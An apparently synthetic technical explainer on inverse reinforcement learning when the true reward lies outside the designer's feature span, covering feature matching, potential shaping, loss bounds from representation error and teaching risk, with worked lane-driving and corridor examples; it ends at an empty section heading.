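# Inverse reinforcement learning when the true reward lies outside the feature span

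## Linear rewards, feature expectations and the feature span

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores every situation an agent can be in, and searches for behavior that collects a high total score. Inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts from the behavior and searches for the reward function behind it. Ng and Russell posed the problem in this form in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. It has since been applied to helicopter flight, driving styles and the prediction of taxi routes, according to Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

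Classic inverse reinforcement learning methods keep the search for a reward manageable by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features a designer has listed in advance, so that only the weights must be learned. This assumption fails when the demonstrator cares about something that no weighting of those features can express. We need a few definitions to explain when this failure causes problems and what those problems are.

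### Decisions, rewards and values

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. It has states, actions and transition probabilities, which give the chance of landing in each next state s' after taking action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The first state is drawn from a start distribution. A reward function R assigns a number to each state, though some papers define it on state-action pairs or on whole transitions from s to s'. A reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

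A policy π is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. Its value is the expected discounted sum of rewards along the way:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ], when π chooses the actions.

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of finding the reward function R that best explains a demonstrator's policy or a set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions), given the rest of the Markov decision process.

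Apprenticeship learning looks for a policy that does about as well as the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward, whether or not the learner identifies that reward. The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) fits a reward in every round, but only as a step towards a good policy, with no guarantee that the reward is the right one. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also distinguishes between copying behavior, where inferring false preferences is acceptable if they help, and understanding a person, where it is not.

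### Why designers choose the features by hand

Abbeel and Ng's example is highway driving. A driver trades off a safe following distance, distance from the curb and pedestrians, a reasonable speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a wish not to change lanes too often. They wrote that although both of them could drive, neither felt able to write down a reward function for driving well. Listing what matters is fairly easy, but it is hard to choose the weights, which can be learned from demonstrations. Replaying a recorded drive would not work because the traffic is different each time.

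The designer's list is the feature map φ, a function that turns each state into k numbers, φ(s) = (φ₁(s), …, φₖ(s)). A linear reward is then

R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s),

where w is the vector of weights. In Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator k was 15: five features for the car's lane (two of them for driving off the road on either side) and ten for the distance to the nearest car in the same lane. Two minutes of driving served as the demonstration.

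Short feature lists also make learning feasible. In another of their experiments, on a 128 by 128 grid, a separate reward for each cell would have meant 16,384 unknowns. They instead divided the grid into 64 blocks and learned one weight for each. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, modeled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 states and described any taxi route with 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. Weights on shared features carry over to roads that no driver in the data took, and to new settings with the same features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) gives this generalization and transfer as the reason so much early work relied on features. However, whoever writes the list also decides, before any data arrive, which rewards the learner can consider.

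### Feature expectations

The feature expectations of a policy, μ(π), are its expected discounted totals of each feature:

μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ].

This is a vector of k numbers, and with a linear reward it contains everything about a policy that bears on its value. The proof takes three lines:

V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

= w·E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π).

The second line substitutes the linear reward. The third factors out w, which is valid because w is the same at every step and sums and expectations are linear.

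A car joins a road from a ramp, picks the middle or the right lane, and stays there for good. With γ = 0.9, a feature equal to 1 at every step after the ramp has a discounted sum of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. The reward has two features, "in the middle lane" and "too close to the car ahead", with weights 0.2 and −0.8. The right lane is empty, so its feature expectations are (0, 0) and its value is 0. In the middle lane the car is too close on 10% of steps, which gives feature expectations of (9, 0.9) and a value of 1.8 − 0.72 = 1.08, so the middle lane is better. If traffic thickens and the car is too close on 30% of steps, the feature expectations become (9, 2.7) and the value drops to −0.36, so the right lane is better. The weights are the same in both cases, but a learner that had only copied the original choice of lane would now be in the wrong one.

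The identity also implies that two policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under every w. Without knowing the weights, a learner can therefore equal the demonstrator's performance by choosing a policy with the same feature expectations, a method called feature matching. The guarantee that the performance is equal depends entirely on the second line of the proof, which replaces the true reward with w·φ.

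### Noisy choice

People do not always take the best option, so many methods assume a noisy-choice model, in which the probability of an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). The number β, the inverse temperature, measures how reliably the demonstrator picks higher-reward options. If one of two options is better by 1 point, the demonstrator picks it half the time with β = 0, about 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. The options may be whole paths, as in the model of Ziebart and colleagues, whose formula has no separate β because the size of the weights has the same effect. They may also be single actions, each scored by the value of taking it and acting optimally afterwards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyzes this version under its common name, Boltzmann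 rationality. The two versions can give different probabilities. For three equally good routes, two of which begin with the same choice, the path version gives each route a third, while the action version gives 50% to the route that branches off alone and 25% to each of the others.

### What "outside the span" means

The feature span is the set of all reward functions of the form w·φ(s). A reward on the 16,384-cell grid is a point in a 16,384-dimensional space, and the 64 block features span a 64-dimensional subspace of it, so almost every reward lies outside the span. Lying outside the span does no harm by itself, because quite different reward functions can rank policies identically.

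Two rewards are behaviorally equivalent when they rank all policies from a given start the same way. Skalse and Abate proved that, in finite processes where every state is reachable, this happens exactly when one reward can be turned into the other by some combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive constant, potential shaping (explained below), and shifting reward among the possible next states of an action while keeping its expected amount fixed. A reward class is misspecified, or the true reward is not realizable in it, when the class contains no reward behaviorally equivalent to the true one. This leaves four kinds of true reward to tell apart.

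The simplest kind of reward lies in the span. The driver's reward on the ramp is an example, because weights of 0.2 for the middle lane and −0.8 for crowding the car ahead reproduce it in every state.

Then there are rewards outside the span that have an equivalent inside it. Potential shaping produces them. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, a potential, to each state, and add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s'. Along a trajectory the additions come to

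[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) remains, and the first part goes to zero as n grows. Shaping therefore lowers every policy's value by the expected potential of the start state, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For example, suppose the driver on the ramp gets an extra 1 point at every step. No weights on the two features can produce that reward, because it is 1 even in the empty right lane, where both features are 0. Yet it is potential shaping with Φ = −10 everywhere (0.9 × −10 + 10 = 1), and it raises the values of both lanes by 10, to 11.08 and 10. This relies on the road being endless. If a task can end, the potential has to be zero in the final state, and a bonus per step then favors policies that prolong the task.

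Other additions to the reward can change the optimal policy. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that, apart from positive linear transformations, potential shaping is the only change guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies without further assumptions about the process. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per step on the way to a goal worth 100, without discounting. If each step towards the goal also earns a 3-point bonus, a step forward and a step back total 2 − 1 = 1, so going back and forth forever yields more than reaching the goal. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 per position towards the goal, the step back yields −4 and the pair totals −2, the same as without the bonus.

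A reward that depends only on the current state can also have no equivalent in the span. Suppose the ramp leads to three lanes, and the designer encodes the lane as a single number: 0 for left, ½ for middle, 1 for right. The driver's reward is 1 in the middle lane and 0 elsewhere, so the true values of the three lanes are 0, 9 and 0. Under any weight w, the model's values are 0, 4.5w and 9w. The middle value is always the average of the other two, so it can never exceed both. Equivalent rewards must rank the lanes the same way, so no potential can make the model's reward equivalent to the true one. Abbeel and Ng's simulator avoided this problem by having a separate feature for each lane, which puts the driver's reward inside the span.

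For a small process with known transitions, linear algebra decides between these cases. Look for weights w and a potential Φ such that, for every state s and action a,

w·φ(s) = R(s) + γE[Φ(s') | s, a] − Φ(s).

If the equations have a solution with Φ = 0, the reward is in the span. If they have a solution with a nonzero Φ, the span contains an equivalent reward. If they have no solution, the span is misspecified. Rescaling the reward needs no separate unknown because w and Φ can be rescaled instead. In the three-lane example, the ramp equations give all three lanes the same potential, and the left-lane equation sets it to 0. The middle lane then requires w = 2 and the right lane requires w = 0, so the equations have no solution.

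The remaining kind of reward depends on history. One example from Abbeel and Ng is a preference for not changing lanes too often. Whether a lane change is one too many depends on how many came shortly before, and a state that holds only lanes and traffic does not include that count. Abbeel and Ng mention the extreme case of a separate feature for every state and action, which lets the learner represent fully general rewards. These features would bring the middle-lane preference into the span, but they could not represent the preference about lane changes unless the state were enlarged to include the count.

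A reward whose formula refers to past states can still be equivalent to one that doesn't. For example, delaying each state's reward by one step multiplies every policy's expected return by exactly γ, so the delayed reward ranks policies the same way as the original and is therefore equivalent to it.

### Misspecification and ambiguity

Even a well-specified learner can rarely identify unique weights. Ziebart and colleagues note that many weights make the same demonstrations optimal, including all zeros, which make every policy optimal. On the ramp in light traffic, any weights with w₁ > −0.1w₂ make the middle lane best. That includes the true (0.2, −0.8) and also (1, 0), the weights of a driver who doesn't mind tailgating. More drives in light traffic can't distinguish the two drivers, but one drive in heavy traffic can, because only the tailgater stays in the middle lane. Skalse and colleagues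 worked out how much of this ambiguity remains with unlimited data for several kinds of demonstrator. A noisy demonstrator is more informative than a perfect one. If β is known, the frequency of mistakes shows how large the differences in reward are, and the data determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution among next states. A perfect demonstrator's choices don't determine even the scale of the reward.

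Ambiguity means that too many weights fit the demonstrations, though a correct one is among them. Under misspecification, the reward class contains no correct answer, and more numerous or varied demonstrations will not add one. (Skalse and Abate use "misspecified" for a wrong assumption about how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Their reward class contains every function of a transition, so it includes every reward that depends only on the state.) The two problems can also occur together, for example if the learner has only the lane-number feature and observes a driver who always takes the middle lane. A positive w makes the right lane strictly better and a negative w makes the left lane strictly better, so the driver acts optimally only under w = 0, the degenerate answer that fits any driver.

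## How much reward is lost when the features fit the true reward imperfectly

A policy that matches the demonstrator's feature expectations performs as well as the demonstrator when the true reward is exactly w·φ. If the true reward differs a little from every weighted sum of the features, the policy can do worse than the demonstrator, but a short calculation gives an upper bound on how much worse. The calculation builds on the guarantee that Abbeel and Ng proved for rewards inside the span.

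### Finding a policy that matches

Their algorithm needs the transition probabilities, a planner that finds the optimal policy for any given reward, and an estimate of μ_E, the demonstrator's feature expectations, averaged over recorded trajectories. Features lie between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the true weights add up to at most 1, so no reward exceeds 1 in size. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

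1. Find the weight vector, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. Stop if that margin is ε or less.
3. Otherwise compute the optimal policy for these weights and add it to the collection.

Finally, the algorithm mixes the policies it has collected. A mixed policy picks one of them at random at the start and follows it throughout, so its feature expectations are a weighted average of those of the collected policies. The final margin, which is at most ε, equals the distance from μ_E to the nearest such average, so some mixture has feature expectations within ε of the demonstrator's.

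A simpler variant, the projection algorithm, skips the search for the widest margin. It keeps a single average μ̄ and uses μ_E − μ̄ as the weights. After each round, it moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line between μ̄ and the new policy's feature expectations.

Suppose the driver on the ramp, in light traffic, takes the middle lane on two trips out of three and the right lane on the third. The lanes have feature expectations (9, 0.9) and (0, 0), so μ_E is (6, 0.6). Starting from the right lane, the projection algorithm takes (6, 0.6) as its weights, which make the middle lane optimal. The point (6, 0.6) lies two-thirds of the way from (0, 0) to (9, 0.9), so the algorithm stops after one round with a policy that takes the middle lane with probability 2/3. Under the driver's true weights, 0.2 and −0.8, driver and learner both score 1.2 − 0.48 = 0.72. The algorithm's weights reward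 tailgating, which the driver dislikes, but the learner's feature expectations still match the driver's.

Each round brings the average closer to μ_E, for a geometric reason. The new policy is optimal for the direction μ_E − μ̄, and the demonstrator's policy was one of the candidates, so the new point lies at least as far in that direction as μ_E does. Sideways it can miss μ_E by at most D = √k/(1−γ), because each of the k feature expectations lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). If μ̄ was at distance d from μ_E, the line from μ̄ to the new point passes within d·D/√(D² + d²) of μ_E, which is less than d. Abbeel and Ng concluded that the algorithm stops after a number of rounds of order

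k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)),

however many states there are. For the ramp with ε = 0.5, the shrinking factor gives a worst case of about 5,350 rounds, where one was enough. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, showed that a plain average of all the policies so far also works and needs at most k/((1−γ)²ε²) rounds, or 800 here. Errors in planning or estimation make the match looser without preventing convergence. In Abbeel and Ng's fuller proof, as *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) reports, they widen the ball around the estimated μ_E that the algorithm reaches.

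The guarantee then takes one line. For a matched policy π̃ and any true weights w,

|w·μ(π̃) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 · ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the inner product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second step holds because weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1 have length at most 1.

### Adding what the features leave out

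Now let the true reward be R(s) = w·φ(s) + e(s), where w gives the closest weighted sum and the residual e(s) is the part it misses. The representation error ε_R is the largest value of |e(s)| over all states. The value of a policy gains a second term:

V(π) = w·μ(π) + E[ e(s₀) + γe(s₁) + γ²e(s₂) + … ].

Every e(sₜ) lies between −ε_R and ε_R, so the second term is at most ε_R(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε_R/(1−γ) in size. Subtracting the learner's value from the demonstrator's gives

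V(π_E) − V(π̃) ≤ ε + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

The 2 is there because the residuals can favor the demonstrator and count against the learner at the same time.

With γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.05, the extra loss can reach 2 × 0.05/0.01 = 10. The largest possible value is 1/0.01 = 100, so a misfit of 5% of the largest reward can cause a loss of 10% of the largest value. This proportion is 2ε_R for any γ, because the maximum extra loss and the largest value both scale with 1/(1−γ). The extra loss itself is at most 1 for the same misfit when γ = 0.9.

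Abbeel and Ng discuss this case in two sentences. They call the degradation "graceful" and bound the loss by O(‖ε‖∞), a constant times the largest residual. The constant includes the horizon factor and equals 200 at γ = 0.99.

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, wrote the factor out. They treat the problem as a game in which the learner chooses a mixed policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst beside the demonstrator. The weights must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so the designer has to know whether each feature is good or bad. In every round their algorithm plans for the current weights, then shifts weight away from features on which the plan did well relative to the demonstrator. Their Theorem 2 guarantees, with high probability, a value of at least V(π_E) + v* − ε, where v* ≥ 0 is the margin by which the best mixture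 beats the demonstrator under the opponent's weights. With exact planning and untruncated trajectories, the number of rounds that suffices is

9 ln k / (2(ε′(1−γ))²), where ε′ = (ε − 2ε_R/(1−γ))/3.

With 15 features, γ = 0.99 and ε_R = 0.05 again, a tolerance of ε = 13 takes about 122,000 rounds, and a tolerance of 10.3 takes about 12 million. At 10 the formula divides by zero. The number of demonstrations the theorem requires grows in the same way, so no amount of data or computation can bring the guarantee down to 10.

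A positive v* can offset some of this loss. In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, one demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection algorithm reproduced both numbers, while Syed and Schapire's algorithm had no collisions or off-road events. This improvement depends on the designer being right that collisions are bad. If the driver enjoys collisions, no nonnegative weight on a "no collision" feature comes close to the true reward, so ε_R is large and the guarantee is weak. Adding a negated copy of each feature removes the assumption about signs, but it also forces v* to zero, so the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

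### When the worst case happens

The loss can come close to this bound. Suppose the agent chooses in the start state between two absorbing states, A and B, with identical features. The true reward is +ε in A, −ε in B and 0 at the start. No weights can give A and B different rewards, so ε_R = ε. The demonstrator always goes to A and earns γε/(1−γ). A learner that goes to B matches the demonstrator's feature expectations exactly but earns −γε/(1−γ). The loss is 2γε/(1−γ), which is γ times the bound, or 9.9 compared with 10 for the numbers above.

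The bound is loose by the remaining factor of γ because both policies begin from the same start distribution, so the residual at the first state cancels. For rewards on states, the bound therefore tightens to 2γε_R/(1−γ). If the reward also depends on actions, the first step can differ and the original bound stands. The extra loss is the sum over states of e(s) times the difference in discounted visits between demonstrator and learner. A learner that goes to A nine times out of ten loses a tenth as much.

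In that example the learner could have gone to A by luck. On the three-lane ramp, the algorithm itself produces the bad policy. The only feature there is the lane number, and the driver earns 1 point per step in the middle lane and nothing elsewhere. With γ = 0.9, the driver's feature expectation is 4.5. Started from the left lane, the projection algorithm gives the lane number a positive weight, which makes the right lane optimal, with a feature expectation of 9. Since 4.5 is halfway between 0 and 9, the algorithm stops at a distance of zero with a policy that flips a coin between the left and right lanes. The driver earns 9 and the learner earns 0, but the algorithm's output doesn't show this difference. A designer who watched the car would notice the problem, but couldn't fix it by choosing another policy the algorithm found, because those all earn 0 too.

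The best weight for this reward is 2/3, which leaves a residual of 2/3 and a bound of 2 × 0.9 × (2/3)/0.1 = 12, more than the actual loss. The residual can leave out potential shaping, which changes the demonstrator's and the learner's values by the same amount, and this tightens the bound. A potential of −5 in every lane and −4.5 on the ramp accounts for ½ point per step in the lanes. With w = 0, the remaining residual is +½ in the middle lane and −½ in the others, so the bound becomes 2 × 0.9 × ½/0.1 = 9, exactly the loss. For the driver who gets an extra point at every step, the raw residual is 1 and the bound is 18, but shaping accounts for all of the residual and the true extra loss is zero. For a small process, a linear program can search over w and Φ together for the smallest residual.

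A learner that copied the driver's lane would have lost nothing in either example. The loss comes from reducing the demonstrations to feature totals before using them. Syed proved that if a learner instead trains a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action in each state, its loss shrinks to zero as the classifier's error rate does, for any bounded reward. Copying still fails when the traffic changes.

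*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) studies a related setting, in which learners fit a reward model to a fixed dataset and then choose a policy. For every such learner, there is a true reward for which the learner has a shortfall of order √(Cε), with a probability that does not go to zero as the dataset grows. Here ε is the average squared error of the best model in the class, and C is larger when the data cover good behavior less well.

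### The matched policy and the learned reward

The guarantee covers only one policy in the environment where the demonstrations took place, not the weights. On the ramp, the projection algorithm produced weights of 6 and 0.6. If traffic thickens until a car in the middle lane is always too close to the one ahead, the middle lane has feature expectations (9, 9). A planner using the algorithm's weights still chooses the middle lane, even though it is worth 1.8 − 7.2 = −5.4 under the driver's true weights and the right lane is worth 0. The true reward was in the feature span, so this failure comes from ambiguity alone.

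The weights that define ε_R, which fit the true reward most closely, would be safer to carry over to a new environment. Planning with them there loses at most 2ε_R/(1−γ) compared with the best policy, as long as the residual also stays below ε_R in the new states. But feature matching does not steer the learner towards those weights, although Abbeel and Ng note that the weights from their driving experiments generally made intuitive sense. For example, collisions and leaving the road had negative weights in the driving style that avoided both.

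Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the learner's model of how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions can also lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The matched policy's loss, by contrast, grows only in proportion to ε_R.

### Wider reward classes

Little in the argument depends on weighted sums. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, describe apprenticeship learning for any class C of cost functions, where a cost is a negative reward. The learner looks for a policy that minimizes

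δ_C = the largest value, over costs c in C, of (learner's expected cost − demonstrator's expected cost).

If C contains the true cost, the learner does at most δ_C worse than the demonstrator. If the true cost is instead within ε_R of some member of C, the same residual argument gives a bound of δ_C + 2ε_R/(1−γ).

The familiar methods correspond to different choices of C. Suppose the learner's feature expectations exceed the demonstrator's by 0.3 on one cost feature and fall short by 0.4 on another. Abbeel and Ng's method uses weight vectors of length at most 1, so δ_C is the Euclidean distance, 0.5. *Stochastic convex optimization for provably efficient apprenticeship learning* (Kamoutsi, Banjac and Lygeros, 2022) allows each weight to be anywhere between −1 and 1, so δ_C is the sum of the absolute gaps, 0.7. Syed and Schapire's game uses nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so δ_C is the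 largest single excess, 0.3.

A small δ_C does not guarantee a small loss if C is too narrow. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives the extreme example of a class that contains only constant functions, under which every policy matches every other perfectly, however far apart their values are. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) let C contain every function of state and action. They proved that, with no penalty on complicated costs, the resulting policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does. The difference in visits, which multiplies the residual, is then zero, so the loss is zero whatever the true reward.

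This works only if the learner knows the demonstrator's visit frequencies. In a large environment, a finite set of demonstrations misses most state-action pairs, and under exact matching the learner could never enter them. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced exact matching with a smooth penalty on differences in visit frequency. They also explain why narrow classes fail. The method has to encode the demonstrator's behavior as a member of C, and if no member explains that behavior well, a policy recovered from the encoding won't reproduce it.

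### A demonstrator the learner cannot copy

A learner may be unable to reproduce the demonstrator's policy even when its reward class contains the true reward. A self-driving car may not recognize the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot has different joints from a person. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, assuming that the true reward belongs to the learner's reward class but that the demonstrator's policy may lie outside its policy class.

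A learner that cannot match the demonstrator's feature expectations also has a loss that more data cannot remove, but it can detect the mismatch. If the ramp has a separate feature for each lane, the middle-lane reward is in the span. But if the learner's car cannot enter the middle lane, the closest it can get to the driver's feature expectations of (0, 9, 0) is (4.5, 0, 4.5), by flipping a coin between the outer lanes. The policy and the loss of 9 are the same as with the lane-number feature, but the distance to the driver's feature expectations is now about 11 instead of zero.

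Espinosa-Dice and colleagues bound the loss of their algorithm by the sum of three terms. Two shrink with more accurate planning and more rounds. The third is H·ε_Π, where H is the number of steps and ε_Π measures how much better unrestricted actions could do than the learner's policies, judged at the demonstrator's states under the worst reward in the class. Like 2ε_R/(1−γ), this term is proportional to the length of the task, and more training does not reduce it. Some condition of this kind seems necessary, because they cite a lower bound by Jia and colleagues under which, without further assumptions, a learner may need a number of queries proportional to the size of its policy class, which can be as large as 2^H.

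*Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the mismatch by behavior, without using a reward class. Its measure is the probability that the closest available policy differs from the demonstrator's at any point in an episode, taking the higher value from the original environment and a changed one.

When the learner cannot copy the demonstrator, the states it starts practicing from also matter. Starting in the middle of a demonstration usually reduces exploration a great deal, but a robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point may be unable to reach that point. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues proved that adding starting states from other data, such as less skilled demonstrations by a robot with the same body, helps when those data cover the states that the learner's best achievable policy visits.

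## How much is lost when the learner cannot see some of the true features

A self-driving car senses the road with cameras and distance sensors, but the person demonstrating to it may care about things its sensors don't measure, such as whether the driver ahead seems distracted. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) studied such learners in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the demonstrator's features, and that each number the learner receives is also a weighted sum of those features. Under these assumptions, a quantity called the teaching risk measures how much of the true reward the learner is missing.

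### The learner's view and the teaching risk

Let the true reward be R(s) = w*·φ(s), where φ(s) lists the demonstrator's k features and the weight vector w* has length 1. The learner receives Aφ(s), where A is a matrix with k columns and one row for each number the learner observes. In the simplest case, A deletes some of the features. It can also combine them, like a sensor that registers only the sum of two quantities.

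The kernel of A is the set of vectors v for which Av = 0. If the feature expectations of two policies differ by a vector in the kernel, the learner's totals for them are identical, so every reward it can represent gives them the same value. The true weights w* are the sum of a hidden part in the kernel and a visible part perpendicular to it. The visible part is a combination of the rows of A, so the learner can represent the reward it defines. The teaching risk ρ is the length of the hidden part. The learner can represent the true reward when ρ = 0, and all of w* is hidden when ρ = 1.

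Suppose the driver on the ramp now has the features "in the middle lane" and "at a safe distance", with weights 0.8 and 0.6, and the learner's car has no distance sensor. Then A = (1 0), the kernel consists of all vectors (0, t), and the hidden part of the weights is (0, 0.6), so ρ = 0.6. If the car's single input is instead the sum of the two features, then A = (1 1), the kernel consists of the multiples of (1, −1), and ρ drops to (0.8 − 0.6)/√2 ≈ 0.14.

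### A bound on the loss

With γ = 0.9, a driver who always takes the middle lane and keeps a safe distance has feature expectations of (9, 9). A learner without the distance sensor can match the driver's middle-lane value while tailgating the whole way, which gives feature expectations of (9, 0). Its true reward is then lower by 0.6 × 9 = 5.4.

In general, when the learner matches perfectly in its own view, the difference between the two policies' feature expectations lies in the kernel. Only the hidden part of w* contributes to the difference in value, which is therefore at most ρ times the length of that difference. Theorem 1 of Haug and colleagues extends this to imperfect matching. If the learner's observed totals are within ε of the demonstrator's, then

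|V(π_E) − V(π̃)| < ε/σ + ρD.

Here D is the largest distance between the feature expectations of any two policies, and σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of A.

The proof splits the difference μ_E − μ(π̃) into a hidden and a visible piece. A maps the hidden piece to zero, so the observed mismatch comes entirely from the visible piece, whose length is therefore at most ε/σ. Because w* has length 1, the visible piece changes the value by at most ε/σ. The hidden piece has length at most D, and only the hidden part of w* acts on it, so it adds at most ρD. On the ramp, D is the distance from (0, 0) to (9, 9), which is 9√2 ≈ 12.7. With perfect matching, the theorem therefore allows a loss of 7.6, while the actual loss is 5.4.

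A learner with zero risk can still lose a lot if σ is small. Suppose the car observes φ₁ and φ₁ + 0.1φ₂. These determine both features, so the kernel contains only the zero vector and ρ = 0. But σ is about 0.07, so a mismatch of 0.1 in the learner's totals can mean a loss of up to 1.4. The same factor 1/σ appears in *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (2023), where a learner chooses among several partial perspectives on the demonstrator. In some of the paper's cases, the loss is unbounded even though the learner matches perfectly in every perspective and the perspectives jointly contain all the information about the features. This cannot happen with linear perspectives and a linear reward, because perfect matches in all of them would make the feature expectations equal.

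ρ also depends on the units of the features. If the designer records safe distance on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its weight falls to 0.06, and after rescaling the weights to length 1 the risk is only 0.07, but D grows from 12.7 to about 90. A low risk is therefore reassuring only if D is not large.

### A perfect match with the opposite value

Haug and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a corridor of five cells, whose rewards are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 before they rescale the weights to length 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move one cell left or right at every step. Each cell has its own feature, and the learner observes only the middle cell's feature. The middle cell's reward is 0, so all of the true weight is on hidden features and ρ = 1.

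The optimal policy heads right and then alternates between cells 4 and 5. With γ = 0.9 and the unscaled rewards, it is worth 6.20. It visits the middle cell once if it starts there or further left, and never otherwise, so its average discounted count for that cell is (1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/5 = 0.542. The mirror-image policy, which heads left and alternates between cells 1 and 2, has the same count but is worth −6.20, the lowest value of any policy. A learner that exactly matches an optimal demonstrator's count can therefore end up with the worst policy. The bound is nearly tight here, since the loss is 12.4 and ρ times the distance between the two policies' feature expectations is 13.1 in these units.

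The demonstrator can improve the learner's worst outcome by performing worse. Suppose it goes to the middle cell as fast as possible and then alternates between cells 3 and 4, which is worth 2.09. The only other deterministic policy with the same count for the middle cell alternates between cells 3 and 2 and is worth −2.09, so the learner's worst outcome rises from −6.20 to −2.09. It rises further, to −1.33, if the demonstrator alternates between cells 1 and 2 when it starts in either of them, and between cells 4 and 5 when it starts anywhere else. This demonstration is worth 1.33. It visits the middle cell as rarely as possible, so a learner that matches it can choose only which way to leave the middle. These improvements apply only to the worst case. A learner that flipped a coin between a policy and its mirror image would average zero whichever demonstration it saw.

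Optimal demonstrations can also be the wrong ones to show a learner that has every feature but can't or won't follow them. *Learner-aware Teaching* (Tschiatschek, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which stars are worth 1 and pluses 0.9, and the learner must keep its probability of being near certain green cells below 10%. The optimal policy is to go to the nearest star and stay there. A learner that matches this policy's feature totals as closely as its constraint allows earns less than it would have from a different demonstration.

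Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, apply a similar idea to robots that act on raw observations. A common approach is to train a teacher policy with a full map, then train a student to imitate it using only what the student sees in front of it. Mammadov and colleagues instead restrict the teacher during training to information that the student can also recover. The student then imitates the teacher more closely and performs better than with strong alternative methods. The mismatch in their work is in what a policy can respond to, whereas in the corridor it is in the features of the reward.

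### Does the best policy look optimal to the learner?

The corridor learner can only represent rewards that put a positive or negative weight on the middle cell, or no weight at all. A positive weight favors the policy with the highest count for that cell (4.65), and a negative weight favors the one with the lowest (0.2). The truly optimal policy has a count of 0.542, so it is suboptimal under every reward the learner can represent except the all-zero reward.

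Proposition 1 of Haug and colleagues generalizes this to every case with ρ > 0. Suppose the feature expectations of all policies fill a region with a smooth boundary, such as a disc of radius 5 around (5, 5). The best policy for weights (0.8, 0.6) is the boundary point furthest in that direction, (9, 8). A smooth boundary has only one outward direction at each point, so no other reward direction makes (9, 8) optimal. A learner that observes only the first feature can represent only rewards along the horizontal axis. It sees a total of 9 where 10 is possible, so the best policy looks suboptimal by 1.

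Theorem 2 limits how suboptimal the best policy can look. For some weight vector of length 1 on the learner's features, the truly optimal policy falls short of the best one by at most

D · ‖A‖ · ρ / √(1−ρ²),

where ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which A stretches any vector. The proof starts from the fact that no policy beats the optimal one under w*. Removing the hidden part of w* can change the comparison by at most ρD, so under the visible part alone the optimal policy is at most ρD short. The learner can represent the visible part, which has length √(1−ρ²), and scaling the learner's weights to length 1 gives the other factors. For the disc the bound is 10 × 0.6/0.8 = 7.5, compared with an actual shortfall of 1. In the corridor the bound is infinite because ρ = 1, although a weight of −1 on the middle cell leaves the optimal policy only 0.34 short.

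### Corners instead of smooth boundaries

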